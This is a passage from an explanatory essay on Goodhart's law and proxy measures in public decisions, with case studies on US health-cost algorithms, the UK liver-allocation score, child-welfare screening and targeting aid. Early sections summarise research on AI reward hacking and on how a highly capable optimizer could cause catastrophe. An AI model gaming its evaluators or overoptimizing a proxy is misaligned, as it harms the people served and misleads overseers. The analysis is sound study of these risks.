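A high correlation between measure and goal therefore doesn't guarantee that strong selection is safe. For the harmful kind of discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.9 justifies narrowing the options to roughly the top half, but no further. A correlation of 0.99 justifies narrowing them to the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

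Those results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is unlikely when the objective omits something that competes for the same resources. In the transit example, the discrepancy is the value of comfort, which optimization reduces. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the discrepancy depends on the goal, the loss can be unlimited, even if the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal. They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the setting that scored best on the measure achieved less than 2 per cent of the goal's best attainable value.

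*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and sorts outcomes by what happens to the goal. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum, and in the weak case, it stalls below its maximum. In the benign case, the goal keeps rising even though the measure no longer correlates with it among the top options.

For normally distributed quantities, each extra point on the measure changes the expected goal by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c the covariance between them. If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, each extra point on the measure raises the expected goal by 0.8 points. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, each extra point lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. This happens because the discrepancy varies more than the goal and tends to be large where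 the goal is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with more frequent extreme values, in which the goal falls to its minimum. Making extreme discrepancies rarer in that example makes the goal fall faster, so a planner cannot judge a measure safe just because large discrepancies are rare.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that optimization needs a firm limit, because nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimization starts to do harm, and general-purpose AI systems are likely to pass it. The transit example supports part of this argument. The objective rises smoothly through the even split, so it gives no sign that true value has peaked there. But a passenger survey would show comfort running out. The argument is strongest where nobody can observe the goal separately from the measure, but public agencies often can, at some cost.

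Limiting optimization can preserve some of its benefits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a highly capable system that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes. Under their assumptions, the system's pursuit of that objective leads to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Yet even with very little information, some objective combined with the right amount of optimization does better than no optimization, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their proof shows that such an amount exists but not how to find it. In the transit example, any budget between those in the first and third rows does better than the first, so the agency would not have to find the peak exactly.

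Past data alone cannot show that a proxy is safe to optimize. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure and the interventions it will guide. For the job centre, that would mean sending some people to extra interviews and seeing whether more of them found work. The analysis also notes that stronger optimization does not always make the outcome worse.

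### What holds optimization back in real agencies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes an optimizer that uses every available resource to pursue one fixed objective as far as possible. Few public agencies work this way, and the differences often protect the people they serve.

Many agencies have slack, meaning resources that currently benefit nobody. At Morse and Kimball's mess station, the two rinsing tubs stood idle about two-thirds of the time, so turning one into a washing tub did the soldiers no harm. Suppose the transit agency starts with one unit each of speed and safety, four of comfort and three wasted. Splitting the wasted units equally between speed and safety raises true value from 4.00 to 5.16 without reducing comfort. This only postpones the problem, because the agency's score is still highest with 4.5 units each of speed and safety and none of comfort. Once the agency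 has eliminated its waste, it can improve its score only by reducing comfort.

The theorem also assumes that attributes compete for the same resources, at least when the limit binds. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that economists distinguish such substitutes from complements, where effort on one task makes another easier. For example, better track maintenance may make trains both safer and smoother. An objective that counts safety and omits comfort would then do less harm, and might even improve comfort.

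Laws, contracts and service standards set minimums. A rule guaranteeing one unit of comfort would stop the transit agency at four units each of speed and safety and one of comfort, with a true value of 5.00. Even a minimum of a quarter of a unit would leave passengers slightly better off than at the start. But somebody has to think of an attribute before setting a minimum for it, and the omitted attributes are often those nobody thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an optimizer that leaves all omitted attributes unchanged can safely pursue a suitable objective. In the transit example, though, that would keep comfort at seven units and leave two for speed and safety, which the agency has already divided in the best way, so passengers would be no better or worse off. A short list of permitted actions is a cruder protection. For example, software that can only choose sites for ambulance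 stations cannot cut the crews' training to pay for another station.

Human discretion also affects the result. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI. In its model, an agent gives weight λ, between 0 and 1, to what its evaluators reward and the remaining weight to the true purpose. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits. If the transit agency's staff give equal weight to the official objective and to what they know passengers need, so that λ is one half, they will choose 4, 4, 1, the same result as guaranteeing a unit of comfort. True value is then below the ideal 5.20 but well above the 4.65 they started with. The proof compares the outcome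 with the ideal, so it does not show that optimization leaves anyone worse off than before.

Employers have long depended on this kind of discretion. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that contracts between people are usually incomplete and rely on outside support, including law and social norms, to work. A bus driver waits for a passenger who is running for the stop, although no contract mentions it. Software that sets the timetable and penalizes every late departure takes that choice away, which in Wang and Huang's terms moves λ towards 1. Removing discretion is not always a loss, because people can also use it against the purpose, as the cobra breeders did.

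More capable software may widen the gap in another way. Wang and Huang assume that each tool an AI system uses adds at least one quality to check, and that each pair of tools that interact adds another. If all pairs interact, ten tools add at least 55 qualities and twenty tools at least 210. The share of qualities that evaluators measure shrinks unless they expand their checks nearly as fast.

Finally, agencies revise their targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can produce steady improvement, but only if the optimizer changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the transit example, an agency that reviewed its objective at the even split would find that passengers now value comfort as much as speed and safety. It could then stop the optimization or add comfort to the objective. An agency that shifts its budget a little each year has time for such a review,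 but if software reallocates the whole budget overnight, the agency may reach the last row of the table before anyone has surveyed the passengers.

Whether the survey leads to a change depends on who can influence the objective. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that institutions have to keep answering the practical question of whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. If the passengers who lose their seats have no say over the transit agency's targets, its managers can keep reporting better speed and safety every year.

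## What happens when a convenient measure stands in for health?

Hospitals and insurers know almost exactly what a patient's care cost last year, but they have no comparable figure for how ill the patient is. Illness and cost usually rise together, so cost is a convenient proxy for need. Survival over a few years is also a convenient measure because registries already record it. Health services in the United States and the United Kingdom have used these two measures to decide who gets scarce care, and researchers have documented in some detail who lost out in each country.

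### Predicting cost to find need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive because they provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind. They worked with a large academic hospital and had access to the software's inputs, objective and scores as well as the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and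 costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for its programme and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

The software predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A model whose predictions match outcomes in this way is called calibrated, and an auditor who checked calibration on cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

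The researchers then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so patients with equal costs were not equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and mistrust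 of doctors, though their data could not separate these causes. The overall averages did not show this gap. Black patients cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 against $7,540, but they were also considerably sicker.

Even a perfect cost forecast would have ranked a patient who received little care below an equally ill patient who received more, so the fault lay in the target variable, the recorded outcome that the model was trained to predict. This case meets the test for a framing error, at least if the programme's purpose was to help the patients with the greatest health needs.

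These programmes were meant partly to save money, which makes the choice to predict cost easier to understand. But they mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a manager who cared only about savings would have had reason to predict the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays instead of total costs.

### Changing the target

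To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme in which equal scores meant equal illness. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This shows how large the gap was. A new model could not be expected to close it completely, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used their actual ones.

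The researchers also trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the target each model predicted. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
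| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy. Yet the choice of model nearly doubled the number of Black patients at the top of the list.

Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

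After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed its prediction target from future cost to an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

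That is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity. It does not show that patients became healthier, because the comparison was between scores and records, and the manufacturer had not yet put the new target into use. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it may understate the needs of people who struggle to see a doctor. The sickest patients also may not be the ones whom extra nursing would help most.

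In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that mismeasured proxies can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this bias is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias. In the hospital case, the gap showed only when someone compared the scores with a measure other than cost.

### A score for donated livers

The UK has too few donated livers for everyone who needs one. Until March 2018, it offered most of them to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients. Since then, a national scheme has offered livers from donors who died of brain death to named patients, most of them ranked by a calculation called the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, says in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it should increase the years of life gained from donated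 livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

The score comes from two statistical models. One predicts how long a patient would survive without a transplant (need), and the other predicts how long they would survive with the liver on offer (utility). The score is utility minus need. It uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the models from registry data and then simulated, on a separate group of patients, who would have received livers under need alone, utility alone and the combined score. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review of transplant policy, reports that ranking by benefit led to fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life across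 the population in simulation.

Both models cover only five years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that data were readily available for this period but not for longer follow-up.

Suppose a 65-year-old would live one more year without a transplant and 12 with one, while a 30-year-old would live three more years without one and 40 with one. The transplant gives the older patient 11 extra years and the younger one 37. Within the five-year limit, however, the older patient gains four years and the younger one only two, so the older patient gets the liver.

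In a 2015 submission quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that capping survival at five years would undervalue transplants for younger people. Ten years later, seven patient organizations made the same point in *NLOS Review* (2025), their joint response to an official review. PSC Support, which published the response, is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties.

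The joint response cites modelling from 2024, based on patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit and some synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had the same median severity of liver disease on the standard UK scale. The score's models nevertheless gave them very different prospects:

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
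| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant but by only 26 days with one. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is around four and a half years for nearly everyone. The half of the score meant to capture benefit therefore hardly affects the ranking, and a scheme designed to weigh benefit against need has mostly ranked people by need.

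Whether this is a framing error depends on which official aim one uses to judge it. If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, it is an error, because even perfect five-year predictions would leave out any years a 30-year-old gains after 35. If the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, ranking mainly by need makes sense, and older patients may be in greater danger. According to the Edinburgh modelling, biases in the waiting-list data may also make the predictions themselves inaccurate. For instance, doctors' earlier choices about whom to transplant affect what the records show about survival without a transplant.

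A longer horizon would not automatically put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without transplants and found a gain of 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. But this study also counted survival only up to a fixed limit, so transplanted patients in their twenties had a "life expectancy" of less than 13 years. The largest gains for young people may come decades after the operation, when few studies still follow them.

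### Complaints and findings about age

The public learned of the issue in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of that investigation, she learned of the score by accident, found that doctors could not override it and she could not appeal, and worked out how it treated age using an online calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

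The published evidence supports a weaker claim, that younger patients were at a large disadvantage but not absolutely barred from an offer. In the Edinburgh modelling, many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach a score likely to bring an offer, while some older patients could reach it with disease too mild to qualify for the waiting list.

The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients also widened. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reported that the gap before 2018 was about 40 days for patients aged 26 to 39. A longer wait does not necessarily mean a higher risk of death, and the Edinburgh researchers noted that death rates had become more equal across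 age groups since the score came into use. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that the choices were difficult and that the system was saving lives.

Its monitoring figures partly support that reply. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that, before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults on the non-emergency list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining it. Afterwards the yearly figure ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. So the scheme did better than the old system in some years but not all, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. Narayanan and colleagues also suggest that some of the gain may have come from sharing livers nationally rather than from the score.

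The score determines who receives a liver in fewer cases than the publicity implied. UK surgeons transplanted about 6,600 livers from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years, and roughly 2,400 of them went through the stage that ranks named patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer by score. Emergency patients come first, children have separate arrangements, and centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. PSC Support calls those livers a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can give them to patients whom the score ranks low.

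Measuring only deaths and survival leaves out much of what patients lose while they wait. In the joint response, one person who waited more than three years recalled being unable to work by the second year. Another had planned suicide. The score does not count such suffering, so a patient who is exhausted or in constant discomfort but unlikely to die soon has little chance of an offer. The patient groups asked for quality of life to count, but acknowledged that it is hard to measure across different diseases.

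### Why cancer appeared to help

A second dispute concerned patients with liver cancer. In a March 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported that these patients had rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. These patients were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they died or deteriorated. The researchers then simulated patients without cancer and added cancer, leaving everything else the same. The patients' chance of an offer fell because the model predicted that cancer would lengthen their survival without a transplant. For a small tumour, predicted survival roughly doubled.

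The error probably arose because the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. People with cancer often join the list because of the tumour, while their liver still works fairly well, so they may live longer on the list than other patients. This difference can hold between the two groups and still be badly wrong as a prediction of what happens when one patient develops a tumour. The error appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models, and examining each model separately would not have exposed it.

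Transplant specialists replied in *The Lancet* that July with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the reply said that younger people with cancer have more stable livers, that cancer often returns after an early transplant, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. These points could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but they do not explain why a patient with a tumour should have a better outlook without treatment than an otherwise identical patient without one.

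Unlike the five-year limit, this was mainly a failure of prediction, since an accurate model of survival with cancer would have removed it. It was also easier to correct. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating Transplant Benefit Score Parameter Estimates* records that by 2020 the scheme's own monitoring committee had raised concerns about offers to cancer patients. The organization re-estimated the models in October 2022, and in May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. The 2022 revision kept the five-year limit. In April 2025, the patient groups were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

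### Where the liver scheme stands

The official review produced a draft report in September 2025, and PSC Support described its proposals in *NLOS: Our Response to the Review*. The draft recommended a simpler score based on need that included quality of life and other clinical factors, and recommended that the new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed extra points for patient groups whom the score would otherwise disadvantage, an immediate appeals process and a tool for calculating priority. PSC Support welcomed most of this but worried about delay, because some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

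Openly basing the score on need would be more honest about what the current score does, but it would give up the attempt to measure benefit. Removing age from the inputs has a similar limitation. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the output a model predicts often matters more for fairness than its inputs, and a five-year target would still undervalue a young person's later decades. They prefer collecting longer-term data, or requiring the ages of recipients to stay close to a distribution that society has agreed on.

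In December 2025, Manas, the medical director for transplantation at NHS Blood and Transplant, announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 *Lancet* letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead efforts to put the review into practice. The old score remained in use in the meantime, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 paper on how centres decide whether to accept an organ, still describes it as the basis for offers to non-emergency patients.

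### Savings as a stand-in for appropriate care

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing a model that pays private companies a share of the spending they avert by reviewing treatment requests. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The companies use AI and other software to help review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

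The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the pilot, says the pilot is meant to protect patients from useless or risky procedures and taxpayers from waste. The agency left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and exempted emergency care. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, and the companies' pay also depends on quality measures. Critics in Congress and the medical profession allege that paying companies from savings will encourage them to refuse care that patients need. This is a prediction based on the incentive, and testing it would require evidence from the refused requests.

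Savings do not show whether patients were refused care they needed. Suppose reviewers refuse 100 requests for a procedure that costs $5,000. Medicare saves $500,000 whether none of the patients needed it or 40 of them did. A company that maximized savings would have no reason to distinguish between these outcomes, so patients depend on the coverage rules, the clinicians and the quality measures to protect them. Independent doctors could check those protections by reviewing a random sample of refusals without knowing what the company had decided, and by following the refused patients to see who later needed more treatment.

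## Should a system find who is at risk, or whom help would help?

When help is scarce, hospitals, schools, child-welfare agencies and anti-poverty programmes can give it to the people most likely to come to harm or to the people it would benefit most. These groups can differ. For example, the sickest patients on a hospital's list are not always the ones an extra nurse would help most. Most prediction software ranks people by risk, partly because an agency can train it on existing records without running an experiment.

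### Risk and benefit

Let Y equal 1 if a bad outcome happens to a person, such as leaving school without a diploma, and 0 if it does not. X stands for what the agency has recorded about the person beforehand. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have without help, and Y(1) the outcome with it. If E[… | X] means the average among people with the same records, an agency could try to estimate any of these:

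- E[Y | X], the risk under past practice: how often the bad outcome happened to similar people, given whatever help they received.
- E[Y(0) | X], the risk without help.
- E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the benefit of help: how far it lowers the risk.

Suppose tutoring would lower Anna's risk of dropping out from 0.80 to 0.75 and Ben's from 0.40 to 0.10. Anna is at higher risk, but tutoring would help Ben more. If a school has 100 students like Anna, 100 like Ben and 100 tutoring places, ranking by risk prevents 5 dropouts and ranking by benefit prevents 30. Better risk scores would not change this, because the scores in this example are already exact. Ranking by risk is therefore a framing error if the school wants to prevent as many dropouts as possible.

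A person at high risk can still benefit little from help. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who plans to move to another city. A model correctly predicts that the student will leave school, but tutoring is unlikely to change that.

### How past help hides risk

Even the risk people would face without help can be hard to estimate from records, because earlier decisions partly caused the recorded outcomes. This problem is called decision dependency. Wang and colleagues describe a model trained on hospital data that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care more often, and the better care had lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care could have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping patients with asthma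 well.

If the records include everything that influenced both who got help and what happened afterwards, E[Y | X] equals the risk without help minus the benefit times the share of similar people who got help. Say the school has tutored nine in ten students like Ben. Its records will show a dropout rate for them of 0.40 − 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.13. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rank Ben below a student with a risk of 0.20 whom nobody has ever tutored, so the school may take away help that was working.

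*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in child-welfare screening. US agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, and workers decide whether to "screen in" each call, which opens an investigation. The researchers had data on over 30,000 calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with more than 1,000 facts about each call and the family's history with county services. They trained two models to predict whether someone would refer the family to the hotline again within six months. One learned from all the calls, so it estimated risk under past practice. The other learned only from calls that workers had screened out, to estimate the risk if nobody investigated.

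Training on screened-out calls gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision the worker made, and investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome.
- Exchangeability: the records contain everything that influenced both the worker's decision and the risk without investigation.
- Positivity: every kind of case had some chance of being screened out.

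In symbols, E[Y(0) | X] then equals E[Y | X, T = 0], where T = 0 means the worker screened the call out. The outcomes of screened-out families show what would have happened to similar families without an investigation.

No one can test exchangeability from the records alone. A worker may hear fear in a caller's voice and screen the call in, although the record doesn't mention the fear. The screened-out calls will then be less dangerous than investigated calls with identical records, and the model will still underestimate risk. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding*, by Coston, Kennedy and Rambachan, proposes a way to bound the error that such missing factors can cause.

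Decision dependency also distorts the usual test of a model, which compares its predictions with recorded outcomes. In Allegheny, the all-calls model looked better on this test because the other model predicted trouble that investigations had prevented. Coston and colleagues also ran the test on simulated data, where they knew each case's outcome both with and without help. The bad outcome appeared in 17 per cent of the records but would have happened in 40 per cent if no one had been helped, and the worse model again scored better on the test.

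They replaced it with a "doubly robust" test, which estimates each call's risk without investigation, then corrects the estimates using the errors on screened-out calls. If workers screened out only one in five calls of a certain kind, the error on each one counts five times, to represent the similar calls they investigated. The result is reliable if either the model of risk or the model of workers' decisions is correct. By this test, the model trained on screened-out calls was better.

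A separate check, based on what social workers did later, pointed the same way. Cases that ended with a child's removal from home were presumably among the most dangerous. If the county had screened in the half of calls with the highest scores, about the same share as it was already investigating, the all-calls model would have missed nearly half of those cases. The other model would have caught 73 per cent. At picking out which investigations would end in removal, the all-calls model did slightly worse than chance. The check depends on social workers being reasonable judges of danger, but the size of the gap makes it hard to dismiss. The better model came from a simple change in the training data, though one that AI models often fail to make without guidance, as Zhang and Coston (2026) found in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*

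Fairness audits can go wrong in the same way. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets tutoring passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. The records then show flagged boys who passed. An auditor would count them as false alarms and conclude that the model was unfair to boys, even though all of them would have failed without tutoring, as the model predicted.

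### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

An accurate estimate of risk is useful only if some help follows from it. In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched an early-warning system that used over 40 facts about each pupil to predict their chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils who had received predictions in eighth grade, at around age 13, and found that it sorted them well. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and under 70 per cent of the high-risk group.

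To find out whether the labels helped pupils, the researchers compared those just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, but schools were advised to attend to the high-risk ones first. If that attention worked, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. The estimated jump was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6, so the data are compatible with no benefit and with a large one. The estimate covers only pupils near the cut-off, and the help that followed a label varied from school to school.

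Other evidence on such systems is mixed. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomized trial in 73 schools in which early-warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but did not affect suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advising and the data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

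Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on school and district data, such as school size and local income. With each model, they selected the 11 per cent of pupils with the highest predicted risk, the same share that the state labelled high-risk. Of the pupils selected with the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those selected with the school-and-district model. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate, helping either group prevents the same number of dropouts.

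That conclusion assumes that both groups benefit about equally. The researchers saw no clear sign that the benefit varied, but their estimates were too imprecise to show much. Pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest they might respond better to help because they were closer to graduating.

Choosing schools instead of pupils also allows for actions such as smaller classes and better buildings. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting by school or district gives "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". But this approach can miss struggling pupils in successful schools. A tenth of the pupils in the test data were not on the school-based list even though the full model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of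 graduating. The approach also relies on Wisconsin's sharp segregation between districts, and the researchers warn against assuming that it would work in a city like New York.

### Testing who responds to a reminder

When an agency chooses at random who gets help, it can estimate how the benefit varies between people. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two such experiments at the City University of New York's community colleges. Students must renew their federal financial aid applications every year, and the experiments tested emails and texts reminding them to do so by a June deadline. The reminders raised the share who renewed on time from 37 to 43 per cent among 25,167 students in 2017, and from 38 to 50 per cent in a larger sample in 2018.

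The researchers used the 2017 data to ask what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half the students. Choosing those least likely to renew on their own turned out to be worse than choosing at random, though it is an intuitive policy because those students have the most room to improve.

| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the full gain in renewals |
|---|---|
| Least likely to renew without a reminder | Less than a third |
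| Chosen at random | Half |
| Highest benefit, estimated directly | 68% |
| Highest benefit, estimated from the chance of renewing without a reminder | 75% |

The direct estimate came from a program that repeatedly split the students by characteristics such as age and grades to find groups in which the reminders had larger or smaller effects. The results were noisy because these differences were modest. The best policy used a simpler model, which predicted each student's chance of renewing without a reminder and then assumed that a reminder multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor.

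If that factor is 1.35, a student with a 50 per cent chance of renewing rises to about 57 per cent, a gain of 7 points. A student with a 5 per cent chance gains less than 2 points, and so does one with a 95 per cent chance. Reminders are therefore most useful for students who are about as likely to renew as not. Many of the students least likely to renew were probably too disengaged from college for a text message to matter, and the reminders had smaller effects on students who had dropped out during the year.

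The experiments therefore support both sides of the argument about prediction. The best policy relied mainly on a forecast of who would fail to renew, and the worst policy used that forecast alone. The colleges needed the randomized comparison to learn how to use the forecast, and to learn that reminding the students most likely to renew also did fairly well here. A stronger form of help, such as an hour with an adviser, might have worked best for students whom the texts hardly affected.

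### When the worst-off should come first

The stakes are higher in anti-poverty programmes than in student aid, because recipients may not have enough to eat. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) examined the choice between targeting need and targeting benefit in a charity's cash-transfer programme in rural Kenya. It used data on 4,749 eligible households, which received the money at randomly varied times. For each household, the researchers predicted how poor it would be without the transfer and how much the transfer would improve its situation. They then compared the most deprived half of the households with the half that would benefit most, though some households were in both groups.

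Without the transfer, consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the most deprived half than in the half that would benefit most. But the transfer raised consumption by 64 per cent more in the half that would benefit most. Households headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain more, while those headed by younger or older people were more likely to be deprived. The poorest may lack the skills, equipment or opportunities to make the most of the money, and this lack may also be part of why they are poor.

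Which households should come first depends on how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone poorer. Economists express this with a welfare function that gives less weight to each extra dollar as consumption rises. Suppose a transfer would add $10 a month to a household living on $100, or $30 to one living on $200. Counting dollars equally favours the better-off household. A logarithmic function, which makes a dollar worth twice as much to the poorer household, also favours the better-off one, with a welfare gain of 0.140 against 0.095. If welfare is instead −1 divided by consumption, a dollar is worth four times as much to the poorer household, and that household comes first.

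In the version published in 2025, Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing households solely by deprivation is unattractive by standard welfare criteria "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive". The programme had already used a simple poverty test to select the eligible 35 to 40 per cent of households, so even the better-off half of this group was poor. The answer also varied with the outcome. More deprived households seemed to gain more on an index of food security, but total food consumption showed the opposite pattern. Haushofer and colleagues think the index understated gains in large households. They add that a government could give cash to those who benefit most while running other programmes to remove the barriers that hold back the poorest.

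Some reasons for putting the worst-off first do not depend on how much they would benefit. A child-welfare agency has a duty to respond whenever it has good reason to think a child is in danger, which is why Coston and colleagues estimated risk in Allegheny instead of benefit. People may also benefit less because of earlier unfairness. If migrants gain less from a business grant because lenders and customers shun them, ranking by benefit gives them less help because they were shunned. And a programme can measure only some of its benefits. Food may matter a great deal to a household with no prospect of higher earnings, but hardly appear in income data.

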